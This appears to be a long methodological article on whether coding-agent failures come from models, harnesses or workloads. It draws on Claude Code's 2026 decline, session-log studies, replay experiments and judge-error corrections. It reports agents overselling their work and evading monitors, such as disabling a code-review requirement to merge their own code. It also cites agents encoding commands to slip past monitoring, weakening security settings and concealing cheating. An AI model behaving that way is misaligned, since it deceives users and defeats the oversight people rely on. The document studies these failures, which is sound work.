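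Anthropic made the third change to prepare for Opus 4.7, which tends to write more than its predecessor. It added an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. After the complaints, engineers ran a wider set of tests while removing the instructions one line at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop this small is hard to detect. If it was from 70% of tasks solved to 67%, a tester would need about 3,800 independent runs with each prompt for an 80% chance of finding it.

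Opus 4.7 came out on April 16, the same day as the instruction. Anyone who switched to it in Claude Code that day got a new model and a harmful prompt together, and could easily have blamed the model for the prompt's effects. If results also worsened that day for people who stayed with Opus 4.6 and received only the prompt, the new model could not have been the reason.

Anthropic does not say what share of users or sessions any of the three changes affected, but it says the API, through which customers connect their own software to the models, was unaffected. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes a statement from a company account that "the models themselves didn't regress."

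### One user's record of the decline

Early in April, before Anthropic published these findings, an analysis of Claude Code sessions appeared as issue 42796 in the program's public GitHub repository. The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the account that posted it to Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD. The text also appears as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* under the account of another developer, benvanik (2026), who says that Claude wrote it from his data.

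The main measure is the number of files the agent read per edit. An agent that reads little before editing is more likely to break code it has not seen. The table lists the weekly figures alongside the changes Anthropic has confirmed.

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Confirmed change that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Model starts deciding how long to reason (February 9) |
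| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Default effort lowered (March 4) |
| March 9 | 2.2 | |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Reasoning bug begins (March 26) |
| March 30 | 1.6 | |

Other measures moved the same way. The share of edits made to files the agent had not recently read rose from 6.2% in the first two weeks to 33.7% in mid-March. The user's interruptions of the agent rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls.

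The analysis concluded that Anthropic had cut the model's reasoning and then hidden the cut. Between March 5 and March 12, the text of the model's reasoning disappeared from the session files, but each piece still carried a coded signature. While both were visible, the signature's length had correlated closely with the text's length (0.97). From the signatures, benvanik estimated that the median piece had shrunk from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of that month.

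Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied in the Hacker News discussion *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* that hiding the text changed only the display. He named two changes that could have reduced reasoning: the lower default effort and "adaptive thinking", introduced with Opus 4.6, in which the model determines how much to reason.

The analysis was right that less reasoning was part of the problem, since two of the three causes Anthropic later found involved lower effort or lost reasoning. But the three causes explain little of what the analysis measured. The number of files read per edit had already fallen by more than half before March 4. The reasoning bug started in the last week of the logs, and the prompt change came after they ended. The owner of the logs also wrote in the discussion that he had been using maximum effort, in which case the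 lower default should not have affected him.

Adaptive thinking fits the dates better, but so does the arrival of Opus 4.6 itself. The user's work also changed, from one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project in February to five to ten or more across ten projects in March. One commenter suggested that so many agents had left the code in a state that no model could easily maintain. The published percentages also imply that the early baseline contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in mid-March. The measure dropped sharply between the first two weeks, before adaptive thinking arrived, so it could change a great deal for other reasons.

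A script that searched for phrases such as "good stopping point" flagged 173 attempts by the agent to stop early or avoid responsibility after March 8, and none before. This figure is among the most striking but also among the weakest, because the user chose the phrases after seeing them during the bad period, which biased the comparison towards finding more of them there.

A few hours after his first reply, Cherny, posting as bcherny, gave a different explanation for another user's failures. He had read five transcripts and confirmed that those sessions used high effort. The model had not reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts, and the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. One person replied that this made a huge difference, but another soon reported more bad results with adaptive thinking off.

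Anthropic's post-mortem does not list this problem. If it was real, the statement that the models did not regress would need to be qualified. The weights of Opus 4.6 may have stayed the same after its release, but how much a model reasons depends partly on its training. Opus 4.6 could therefore have had a weakness that its predecessor lacked, and users who noticed a change in February could have been noticing a difference between the two models.

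### Onset, location and recovery

When a software release causes failures, they should begin when each user receives that release. A decline after a lucky start and the effects of time on the machine both depend on when each person began using the model. An analyst can separate these by plotting failures by calendar date and then by days since each person's first session. A faulty release should produce a sudden rise in the first plot and a more gradual one in the second. In launch week, though, nearly everyone has started at the same time, so the two plots look alike.

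Dates are most useful when the software and the model change on different days. Sonnet 4 was already in use when its routing fault began, and Anthropic has said that it does not change a model's weights without giving it a new version number, so new weights could not explain the jump in complaints on August 29. The complaints about GPT-5-Codex are harder to interpret because they began around the model's launch. The complaints from July 2026 are also harder to interpret because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol that month along with a new product, ChatGPT Work, and a redesigned desktop app. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* reports that the company admitted some existing workflows with several agents had got worse. The date alone is not enough to tell whether the model or the app was responsible. OpenAI based its explanation of that month's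 file deletions on the commands and permissions involved.

Another sign is that failures cluster on certain servers or settings. A large problem confined to one of these may barely change the overall failure rate. Suppose an agent fails ten times as often when its requests reach the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go there, the overall failure rate rises by only 7%, which a company could easily mistake for noise. If 16% go there, the rate more than doubles. Comparing the two groups of servers would show the tenfold difference in both cases.

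Such clustering does not rule out the model as a cause, because some failures occur only when a particular model runs on a particular setup. The company can check by running a second model on the same servers with the same settings.

Failures in other companies' products can also count against a harness explanation. On a forum for Cursor, a programming tool with its own harness, Peter_Jaeger complained in *Is Opus 4.6 broken?* of buggy code and unfinished plans that he had not seen before. Commenters on Hacker News described similar trouble with Opus 4.6 in GitHub's Copilot. Bugs in Claude Code could not have caused these problems, but adaptive thinking or changes in the other products could have. The problems may also have been ordinary bad luck that people noticed because so many were discussing Claude.

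Recovery after a fix is good evidence of what caused a decline if nothing else changed, including the weights. For example, a developer who used Opus 4.6 at the default effort throughout March and saw her results improve on April 7 would have reason to blame the setting. But Anthropic published no failure rates from before and after its fixes, and by the last fix Opus 4.7 was out and many users had presumably changed models. In 2025 the company reversed several changes between September 2 and September 12, so a user whose results improved then could not tell which reversal had helped.

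Engineers can get better evidence by reproducing the fault. For the token-selection bug of 2025, they wrote a short piece of code that gave wrong results on TPU chips and correct ones on ordinary processors. This let them confirm the bug without waiting for complaints to fall, but it did not show how many complaints the bug had caused.

### Limits of company findings

Companies decide what to investigate and how much to publish. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. InfoQ (2026) reports that some users thought Anthropic's post-mortem was incomplete because it did not discuss how Claude Code hands some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model. Users who chose Opus may then blame it for work that Haiku did.

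A thorough search of any large system will also find faults that have nothing to do with the complaints. Suppose engineers would find minor faults in nine months out of ten, whether or not users were unhappy. Finding such faults after a wave of complaints would be almost no evidence that they caused it, since the likelihood ratio could be at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Engineers learn more by checking whether the people who complained are the ones the fault affected, and whether it would produce the symptoms they reported. OpenAI could check this for the answers that switched language, but a bug that affected fewer than 1 in 400 sessions can't explain a widespread decline.

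Outside tests in 2026 also left it unclear whether Claude had declined. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* describes benchmark results that some people took as proof that it had. The researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the earlier and later results came from different sets of tasks, and that scores on the shared tasks had changed little. Nolan cites a security company's finding that Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of programming tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures compare different models, so they do not show whether Claude Code became worse during March.

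Users may be right about a decline even if the company finds no large fault. Anthropic's tests missed real problems in both 2025 and 2026, so a clean result from tests like these is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Faults can also affect only some kinds of work. Several people in the Hacker News discussion had noticed no decline in Claude Code. One thought this was because his team already made the agent research and plan each change as separate steps, which would compensate for a model that had stopped doing so on its own.

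## Failure rates measured in real sessions

User complaints and company investigations both start with sessions that somebody already believes went wrong. A researcher who examines every session from some period, or a random sample of them, also sees the sessions that went well, and so can calculate a failure rate. The researcher can also find failures that nobody reported.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, distinguish failures the user notices and reacts to from those the user never catches, where the user may even thank the model for a wrong answer. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for failures, but counted only those the user objected to. They found 16,118, of which 11 did damage that was hard to reverse. The count leaves out bugs that developers fixed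 without comment, so a model would look worse than another if its mistakes were easier to spot.

Random samples work poorly for rare failures such as deleted files. A company would have to search all its sessions for suspicious deletion commands and then read the matches.

### A study of 8,600 coding sessions

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) provides one of the few public estimates of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, based on about 8,600 sessions. Roughly 5,000 belong to a public collection that *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) introduced. Open-source developers contributed those sessions by installing a logging tool and agreeing to publish what it recorded. The rest come from Transluce's own programming work.

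The study measures two behaviours. "Overselling" means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supports, such as reporting that tests passed when the agent never ran them. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission. In one session, a project required a review before anyone could merge new code. The agent switched the requirement off, merged its own code, and switched the requirement back on.

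A case counted as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, for example if unreviewed code went into live use. If severity was unclear from the transcript, the judge had to answer no.

Claude Opus 5 judged every session using detailed instructions. Claude Fable drafted the instructions from short descriptions and annotated examples, and the researchers revised them by hand. They tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, checked cases marked severe, and compared the judge's answers with a small set they had labelled themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed each severe verdict by writing the strongest argument that the behaviour was absent and deciding whether the verdict should stand.

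| | Public collection | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The rates of 1.9% and 1.8% for severe cases apply only to the public sessions. Across both sets of sessions, the rate for each behaviour would be about 1.1%. Monitor evasion was about 20 times as common in the public sessions as in Transluce's own. Differences in tasks, users, instructions and models could all have contributed to that gap. It is much larger than any gap between models in the next table, which covers the public sessions.

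| Model | Overselling | Sessions | Monitor evasion | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 62.2% | 37 | 25.0% | 36 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 54.5% | 101 | 10.7% | 103 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 39.6% | 487 | 11.5% | 495 |
| Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 166 | 6.0% | 168 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.5% | 3,741 | 16.0% | 3,928 |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.4% | 46 | 12.5% | 48 |

Opus 4.6 evaded checks 2.7 times as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.5. If the sessions are independent, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since Opus 4.5 had 10 cases and would have had about 27 at Opus 4.6's rate. But Transluce warns that comparisons between models are unreliable because each model ran on a different, non-random subset of the sessions, so the difference doesn't establish that Opus 4.6 is worse.

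A single user accounted for 41 of the severe cases, almost half the total for monitor evasion. Without those cases, the severe rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%. The user may have had so many because their projects had explicit rules about code review. An agent can only evade a check that exists, so the relevant sessions are those with a check in place. If this user worked mainly with Opus 4.6, part of that model's higher rate reflects one person's strict rules.

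Opus 4.7 had six cases in only 48 sessions, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 25%, nearly the whole range in the table.

The public collection also omits some of the worst sessions. The logging tool publishes a session only when the developer saves the resulting code to the project, so sessions in which the developer abandons all of the agent's work never appear. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up an extra 10% and all scored zero, the average success score would fall from 73.2 to 65.9 out of 100. About 16% of the sessions in their September 2026 release come from the logging company's own project, which is another reason not to treat the collection as typical.

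### OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's agents

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 Thinking was checking 99.9% of the company's internal coding-agent traffic. The monitor had found agents encoding commands to get past monitoring, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, trying to upload files to the public internet, and writing text meant to manipulate the user into following instructions. OpenAI had not detected sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

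Because coverage is so broad, finding no cases is more informative than in a small sample, but only for behaviour that the monitor can recognise. OpenAI described frequencies with categories such as "rare" and "never", which are too coarse for comparing two models because a behaviour could become five times as common and still be classed as "rare". As with Sol, rates inside the company may also differ from those outside it.

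### Giving both models the same mix of work

Even with complete records, a difference in workload can look like a difference between models. Suppose two models each fail in 0.1% of routine sessions and 2% of unusual ones. Unusual sessions make up 10% of the old model's work and 50% of the new one's, as might happen in the new model's first days on people's machines. Each model handles 10,000 sessions, and all figures are illustrative.

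| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine sessions | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures in routine sessions | 9 | 5 |
| Unusual sessions | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures in unusual sessions | 20 | 100 |
| Overall failure rate | 0.29% | 1.05% |

The new model's overall rate is 3.6 times as high, although the models do equally well on each kind of work. An analyst can remove the gap by standardisation, which means calculating what each model's rate would be if both had the same mix:

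$$\text{standardised rate} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Here *r* is the model's failure rate on tasks of kind *k*, and *w* is the share of that kind in the chosen mix. With the old model's mix, each model's rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%. With the new model's mix, each rate is 1.05%, so the rate ratio is 1 with either mix.

Without this step, even an improvement can look like a decline. If the new model failed 20% less often than the old one on both kinds of work, its overall failure rate would be 0.84%, still 2.9 times the old model's.

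The choice of mix matters when the models differ on only some kinds of work. If the new model fails in 4% of unusual sessions and otherwise matches the old model, the rate ratio is 1.7 with the old mix and about 2 with the new mix. A developer deciding whether to switch should use the mix she expects. If the old model never attempted some kind of task, no weighting can show how it would have done.

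Failure rates in real sessions vary widely by task. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts overall, but after 74% of prompts in two groups, those about the visible parts of apps and websites and those about problems with version-control records. The rates also depend on who contributes the sessions. Between the April and September releases of their data, the share of agent-written code that users kept rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Agents may have improved, but the number of projects also grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

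### Comparing similar sessions

Two broad categories miss some of what makes a task risky. An analyst can instead match each new-model session with an old-model session on a similar task, perhaps in the same project and of about the same size, and drop sessions that have no match. This makes the comparison fairer but limits it to work that people gave to both models. The most unusual jobs, which may cause the most damage, are the most likely to have no match.

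Some differences in failure rates come from the user or the project rather than the model. Tang and colleagues found that a session had a 51.9% chance of containing a failure the user objected to if the previous session in the same project contained one, and a 33.6% chance if it didn't. Comparing the two models within each user or project removes such differences if they stay constant.

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that each model fails in 1% of reckless users' sessions and 0.1% of careful users' sessions. Reckless users have 1,000 sessions with the old model and 4,000 with the new one, while careful users have 9,000 and 6,000. The new model then has 46 failures in 10,000 sessions and the old one has 19, a rate ratio of 2.4.

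A within-user comparison applies the reasoning of the earlier binomial test to each person separately, again assuming that the models are equally reliable. If every reckless user had 80% of their sessions with the new model, it should have 80% of that group's 50 failures, or 40. If every careful user had 40% of their sessions with it, it should have 40% of that group's 15 failures, or 6. The expected total is 46, the same number the new model had, so these figures give no reason to think it is worse.

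This method uses only people who worked with both models and had at least one failure, which can leave very little data. It also can't correct for changes in how a person works over time. If everyone switched to the new model and stopped reading commands in the same month, failures caused by their carelessness would be wrongly attributed to the new model. People who used both models in the same weeks provide better evidence.

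Grouping sessions by permissions and by how long the model has been used on the machine controls for some of these changes. An analyst would compare the two models' full-access sessions with each other, and likewise their first ten sessions on a machine. Ideally, the old model's first sessions would come from people who installed it recently, because sessions from its launch may have used an older harness.

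A model can affect which permissions people grant it, so adjusting for permissions needs care. If a new model has more trouble working in a sandbox, as Codex did for one user in the March 2026 forum thread, more of its users will end up in full-access mode and lose files there. Comparing only sessions with the same permissions shows how the models differ under those permissions, but it leaves out this harm and so understates the overall effect of switching to the new model.

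Each additional split also leaves fewer failures in each group. Five kinds of task, two permission settings and three ranges of time on the machine make 30 groups, so the old model's 29 failures in the table above would average fewer than one per group. Analysts usually handle this with a regression that estimates a single rate ratio for all the groups, but that ratio can be misleading if the new model is worse only in full-access mode.

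### Differences that the records do not show

Two sessions labelled "database migration" can carry very different risks. One may involve a small test database with a backup, and the other a company's only copy of its customer records. If the logs don't record the difference and people give the new model the harder migrations, it will look worse even after every adjustment described above.

An analyst can still work out how large the hidden difference would have to be. If the adjusted rate ratio is still 3, a single unrecorded feature of the task could explain all of it only if that feature were at least three times as common in the new model's sessions and made failure at least three times as likely. Such a difference is plausible in a model's first week, when people are trying jobs they had saved up, but less so after six months of ordinary use.

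The same problem arises when users choose a model for each task, even if the comparison is made within each user. A developer with both models open may give the new one the jobs she expects the old one to fail. Assigning the model at random prevents this. Transluce concludes that a proper comparison of agents would require replaying the same tasks with each one.

### Errors by automated judges

People can't read millions of sessions, so most large studies use a language model to decide which ones contain a failure. The judge misses some failures and raises false alarms about harmless sessions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the resulting rate, which in the case of failures is

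$$p = \theta\, q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

Here θ is the true failure rate, *q*₁ is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and *q*₀ is the share of harmless sessions that it correctly passes. When failures are rare, nearly all sessions are harmless, so even with a low false-alarm rate the judge can flag more harmless sessions than real failures.

Suppose two models each fail in 1% of 10,000 sessions, and the judge catches 90% of the failures. It also wrongly flags 1% of the old model's harmless sessions and 3% of the new model's, perhaps because it misreads the new model's writing style. The judge would flag 189 of the old model's sessions and 387 of the new model's, so the new model would seem to fail about twice as often.

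Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend measuring the judge's errors on sessions that people have labelled, then solving the equation for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Correcting with the judge's actual error rates on each model's sessions gives a failure rate of 1% for both. But if the analyst measured the judge's errors only on the old model's sessions and used them for both models, the new model's corrected rate would be 3.2%, and the false gap would widen from about twofold to more than threefold.

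*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's errors can depend on the model it is judging. In the study, each judge model's own answers to multiple-choice questions served as the key for marking other models. The judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because judge and model often chose the same wrong answer. They gave too little credit to more accurate models, so an older judge could underrate a new model that is more accurate than it is. The researchers advise checking each pairing of judge and model separately, which seems sensible for long coding sessions too, although judging those is a different task.

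In Transluce's study, the judge and all six models in the comparison came from Anthropic. The second check used a model from another company but reviewed only severe verdicts, so it could remove false alarms but not recover severe cases the first judge had missed. At the published rates, the 100 random sessions used in development would have contained only about two severe cases of each behaviour, too few to show how many the judge missed.

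Some judgments are also harder than others. Tang and colleagues compared their judge with labels that two researchers had agreed on. It matched the labels 96% of the time on whether the session showed that a problem had been resolved, but only 64% of the time on how serious the damage was. The researchers had initially agreed with each other on severity in 71% of cases. An earlier stage of the study had produced 29,896 possible failures, and a second check by the same model rejected almost half. In some of the rejected cases, the model had criticized what the agent did but the developer had not objected.

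Researchers can practise on sessions that others have already labelled, such as the 10,919 agent transcripts in METR's *MALT* (2025), but a judge's accuracy there may not carry over to a new model. To compare two models, people could read every flagged session. In the example above, they would read 576 sessions and confirm 90 real failures for each model. Missed failures are much harder to find. The judge missed only ten for each model, about one in every 1,000 unflagged sessions, so a random check of a few hundred would usually find none. If the judge had caught 90% of the old model's failures but only 60% of the new one's, the new model would appear to fail a third less often even if both failed equally often, and reading the flagged sessions would not reveal the mistake.

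## Rerunning tasks with one thing changed

In records of real sessions, one model may have had more dangerous work than the other. A replay removes that difference by giving both models the same task from the same starting state. An analyst can also replay a task that a user ran only once a hundred times to measure how often it goes wrong.

### How to run a replay

Suppose the new model has deleted the developer's folder of test data during a clean-up. To replay the task, she needs a copy of the machine from before the deletion, including files, links, installed programs, settings and credentials. She also needs her exact request, the harness version and its standing instructions, the permissions, the model version and its reasoning effort. She loads all of this into a disposable virtual machine and replaces live databases with dummies, because the replay could destroy real data.

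Before the first run, she defines the failure, for example as "any file outside the task folder is missing at the end". She should check the disk rather than rely on the agent's account. In cheating tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

She then reruns the unchanged task, perhaps 100 times, to learn how often the failure recurs. She also runs three more sets of 100, changing only the model in one, only the harness in another, and only the environment in the last, for example by removing a misleading link. If she mixes the four sets in random order over the same days, slow servers will affect them all alike. Some runs will crash because of her own equipment, so she needs to set a rule in advance for excluding them.

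Changing only the model is hard because models from different companies run on different servers and have different content filters, and a harness may send each model its own instructions. Even two models from one company can receive different instructions, as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have when OpenAI stopped using its extra cautionary prompts.

Software engineers have long compared versions of ordinary programs by differential testing, in which they give both versions the same input and investigate any difference in output. With agents, a single difference means little because runs with the same setup also differ, so the analyst has to compare failure rates. Pairing runs by starting state makes this comparison more precise, since hard and easy tasks then affect both sides equally. Jarmak recommends this item-by-item comparison and concludes from a review of 164 scholarly works and 100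 practitioner records that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system.

Some companies already sort failures by component. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the food-delivery company Meituan trains its own customer-service model to replace GPT-5.4. For each confirmed failure, an outside model decides whether the fault lay with the company's model, its written procedures, a tool or the harness. Only the model's own errors go into training, and the owners of the other components fix theirs. Because its rules keep changing, Meituan judges each failure by the rules in force when it happened. A replay should be judged by those same rules, or an agent that correctly followed last month's refund policy will appear to have broken this month's.

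Sorting failures by cause depends on judgement, which rerunning the task can test. If a tool caused a failure, repairing the tool and changing nothing else should make the failure disappear.

### What the pattern of results implies

The developer's new model arrived with a new setup. To separate their effects fully, she needs to test all four combinations of old and new model and setup. The table gives illustrative failure counts for 100 runs of each combination.

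| Old model, old setup | New model, old setup | Old model, new setup | New model, new setup | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 | The new model fails more in either setup |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | The new setup causes failures with either model |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 | The failure needs both the new model and the new setup |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Either change is enough |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | The task is dangerous for both models |
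| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The failure is rare, or the replay lacks something that caused it |

People usually start with the combination that failed and swap one part, which can mislead them. If the failure happens only when the new model runs in the new setup, going back to either the old model or the old setup fixes it, and someone who tries only the old model will blame the new one. If the new model or the new setup is enough to cause the failure on its own, neither swap helps, and the task itself seems to be at fault until someone tries the old model in the old setup.

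In the third row, the new model adds 18 percentage points to the failure rate in the new setup and nothing in the old one. The interaction is the difference between those two effects, also 18 points. Its margin of error is about 9 points because it combines the random variation of all four sets of runs. Detecting smaller effects takes far more runs. To have an 80% chance of telling a 20% failure rate from a 10% one, she would need about 200 runs of each model.

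### Choosing where to start

A replay can start at the beginning of a task or at a recorded point just before the failure. Starting late saves time and makes a rare failure much easier to reproduce, but it measures something different. The probability of a failure is the product of two others:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{reaching the danger}) \times P(\text{failure after reaching it})$$

Suppose an agent is about to delete a temporary folder whose recorded location is wrong. The old model reaches this point in 1 of 500 runs and the new one in 1 of 50, and from there each deletes the wrong folder 20% of the time. Overall, the new model deletes the wrong folder ten times as often (0.4% of runs against 0.04%), but replays from that point would show no difference between the models. OpenAI's comparison of Sol with GPT-5.5 has the same limitation because it started partway through recorded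 sessions.

The mistake may also have happened before the step where the replay starts. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of those Claude traced the fault to an earlier step, often a false assumption in the plan that the marked step then acted on. A second model that took over at the marked step would inherit the assumption and might fail too, which would wrongly suggest that the first model was not at fault. No human has yet checked Claude's readings, but each one cites particular steps, which makes checking possible.

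### The same exercise with two Gemini models

In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran one security exercise with Gemini 2.5 Flash and later repeated it with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agent had to find a value generated for that run, complete eight other steps, and then use the value to reach the final result. The harness, its limits and the 92 starting states were the same for both models.

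Early runs suggested that the older model often failed because it kept trying to log in to a service when it should have been reading web pages. To test this, the researchers ran every starting state three times: once with no message, once with a hint about which services were web pages, and once with an irrelevant message of the same length. The irrelevant message matters because any interruption might change what an agent does. The table leaves out runs that broke down for technical reasons, along with the other runs from the same starting state.

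| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value, irrelevant message | 57 of 87 (65.5%) | 90 of 91 (98.9%) |
| Found the value, hint | 83 of 87 (95.4%) | 72 of 91 (79.1%) |
| Finished, irrelevant message | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Finished, hint | 94.3% | 30.8% |
| Finished, among runs that found the value | 97.6% | 36.1% |

The hint helped the older model find the value and made the newer one worse at it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the hint and the irrelevant message led to different outcomes in 32 starting states, and the hint did better in 29 of them. If the hint made no difference, each of the 32 would be a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

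$$\frac{2\left[\binom{32}{0} + \binom{32}{1} + \binom{32}{2} + \binom{32}{3}\right]}{2^{32}} \approx 0.0000026$$

With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the outcomes differed in 20 starting states, and the irrelevant message led to the better outcome in 19 of them. The probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance is about 0.00004. The newer model also finished less often with the hint than with the irrelevant message, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

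The newer model finished the exercise 44% of the time and its predecessor 64%, but they failed at different points. The older model usually failed before it found the value, while the newer one found the value and failed afterwards. A user who saw only the final results would conclude that the newer model was worse at the exercise, and might reuse the hint that had helped the older model, which would make the newer one's results worse. The hint's effect also supports the idea that instructions written for one model can harm its successor's performance, though this evidence comes from one message in one exercise.

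Shao and colleagues don't know why the newer model failed after finding the value. The fixed settings may have contributed. Both models could write at most 1,024 tokens per reply, and the harness ended a run after the agent made 12 formatting errors in a row. Limits that suited the older model could have hampered a newer one that writes longer replies. Using the same harness makes the comparison controlled, but the harness may not suit both models equally well.

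In the larger study, the agent did slightly worse with the irrelevant message than with no message, at 65% against 73%. The pilot study of five starting states would have misled the researchers into thinking the message helped, because the agent found the value in four of five runs with it and in two of five with no message.

### Whether a failure comes back on similar tasks

Replaying one task shows whether a failure recurs on that task. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether it recurs on others. When an agent fails, the system proposes a cause and builds new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, the data or the file format. For example, if an agent computed a total but never saved the report, a new task might start from a database but still require a saved file. The researchers attribute a mistake to the agent if it recurs in at least two-thirds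 of the new tasks, with a minimum of three.

They tested 22 pairings of model and harness in 347 environments and collected 1,244 failures with explanations. They followed up 94 of the explanations with at least three new tasks each. The mistake met the two-thirds standard in 20 of these cases, recurred less often in 26, and never recurred in 48.

About half of these mistakes disappeared when the details of the task changed, although the agent and the suspected trigger stayed the same. Some of the 48 were probably recurring mistakes that happened not to appear. If an agent makes a mistake 10% of the time and the researchers run it three times on each of three new tasks, they will see no recurrence in 39% of cases. The mistake would meet their standard in only 18%.

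The researchers also looked for failure modes that persist when the model or harness changes. They compared three GPT-5.6 models in one harness, and Claude Sonnet 5 in four harnesses. Two of the three model pairs and two of the six harness pairs shared at least one failure mode, compared with 26 of the 181 pairs not related in this way. Related pairs therefore seem to share more failures, but nine pairs are too few to show whether failures follow the model or the harness. One of the four harnesses timed out in 46% of its runs, compared with 12% to 13% for the others. When the researchers counted only completed runs, just one harness pair still shared a failure mode.

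The number of failures found for each model can't be compared directly, because the system adapts its search to the agent it is testing. It sorted GLM-5's failures into 35 groups and those of its successor, GLM-5.2, into 6, but in a replay with 18 matched runs of each model on fixed tasks, the difference between them was well within chance (*p* = 0.45). Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had different outcomes in seven matched runs, and one of them did better in six of the seven. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 13% of the time. Only very large gaps stood out from chance, such as the one between Kimi K3, which failed 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano, which failed 94% of the time. Even those figures depend heavily on two tasks, because twelve of the 18 runs came from two environments.

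Replay tasks can be faulty. In 1,451 rounds of test-building, automatic checks rejected 349 drafts because the reference solution failed or an agent could pass by doing nothing. A reviewing model rejected another 638, most often because an agent could earn credit without doing the intended work. Of 20 finished environments checked by hand, 6 still had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. An analyst who builds her own replay should confirm that a correct solution passes before she counts any agent as having failed.

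### Adding harmless faults to the environment

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested how agents react to ordinary faults in their environment, such as a missing file, a denied permission, a dead link or a website that refuses repeated requests. They gave the agents simple requests, such as summarising a file, and ran each kind of request both with and without a fault. The experiment covered eight models and four harnesses.

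The agent did something at least moderately unsafe in 1,244 of the 1,920 runs with a fault, such as searching unrelated files, weakening a security setting or emailing a stranger to ask for the missing data. (Huang and colleagues also collected 1,244 failures, but this is a coincidence.) Faults made runs two to three times as long, and faulty runs with unsafe behaviour were longer than those without it. Agents told the user about only half of what they had done.

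The researchers ran GPT-5 in all four harnesses, with 228 faulty runs in each. With Codex, it made 80 false or unsupported claims in 120 runs with a missing web page. With each of the other harnesses, it made one or two. GPT-5 changed access controls 13 times, 10 of them with Magentic-One. However, these results compare whole setups rather than harnesses alone, because the researchers gave Codex and one other harness full access to files and commands.

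The kind of fault mattered even more. GPT-5 took 151 unsafe actions in 72 runs where it lacked permission to read a file, and four in 72 runs where part of a web page was missing. The requests also differed between the two sets of runs, so the faults may not explain the whole gap.

Five of the 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour became steadily more common from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and also from the smallest GPT-5.4 model to the largest. All five involved searching more widely or getting around a barrier. Jha and colleagues present the trend as tentative because they had fewer runs of the other models than of GPT-5.

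If the trend is real, a new model and the conditions of its first days on a machine could together make failures worse. A newly set-up computer probably has more missing files and wrong permissions than one that has been in use for months. A more capable model would react to those faults more inventively and do more damage, and the damage would decline as the user fixed the faults. Comparing the two models on a machine without these faults would miss most of the difference between them.

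### Harness faults blamed on agents

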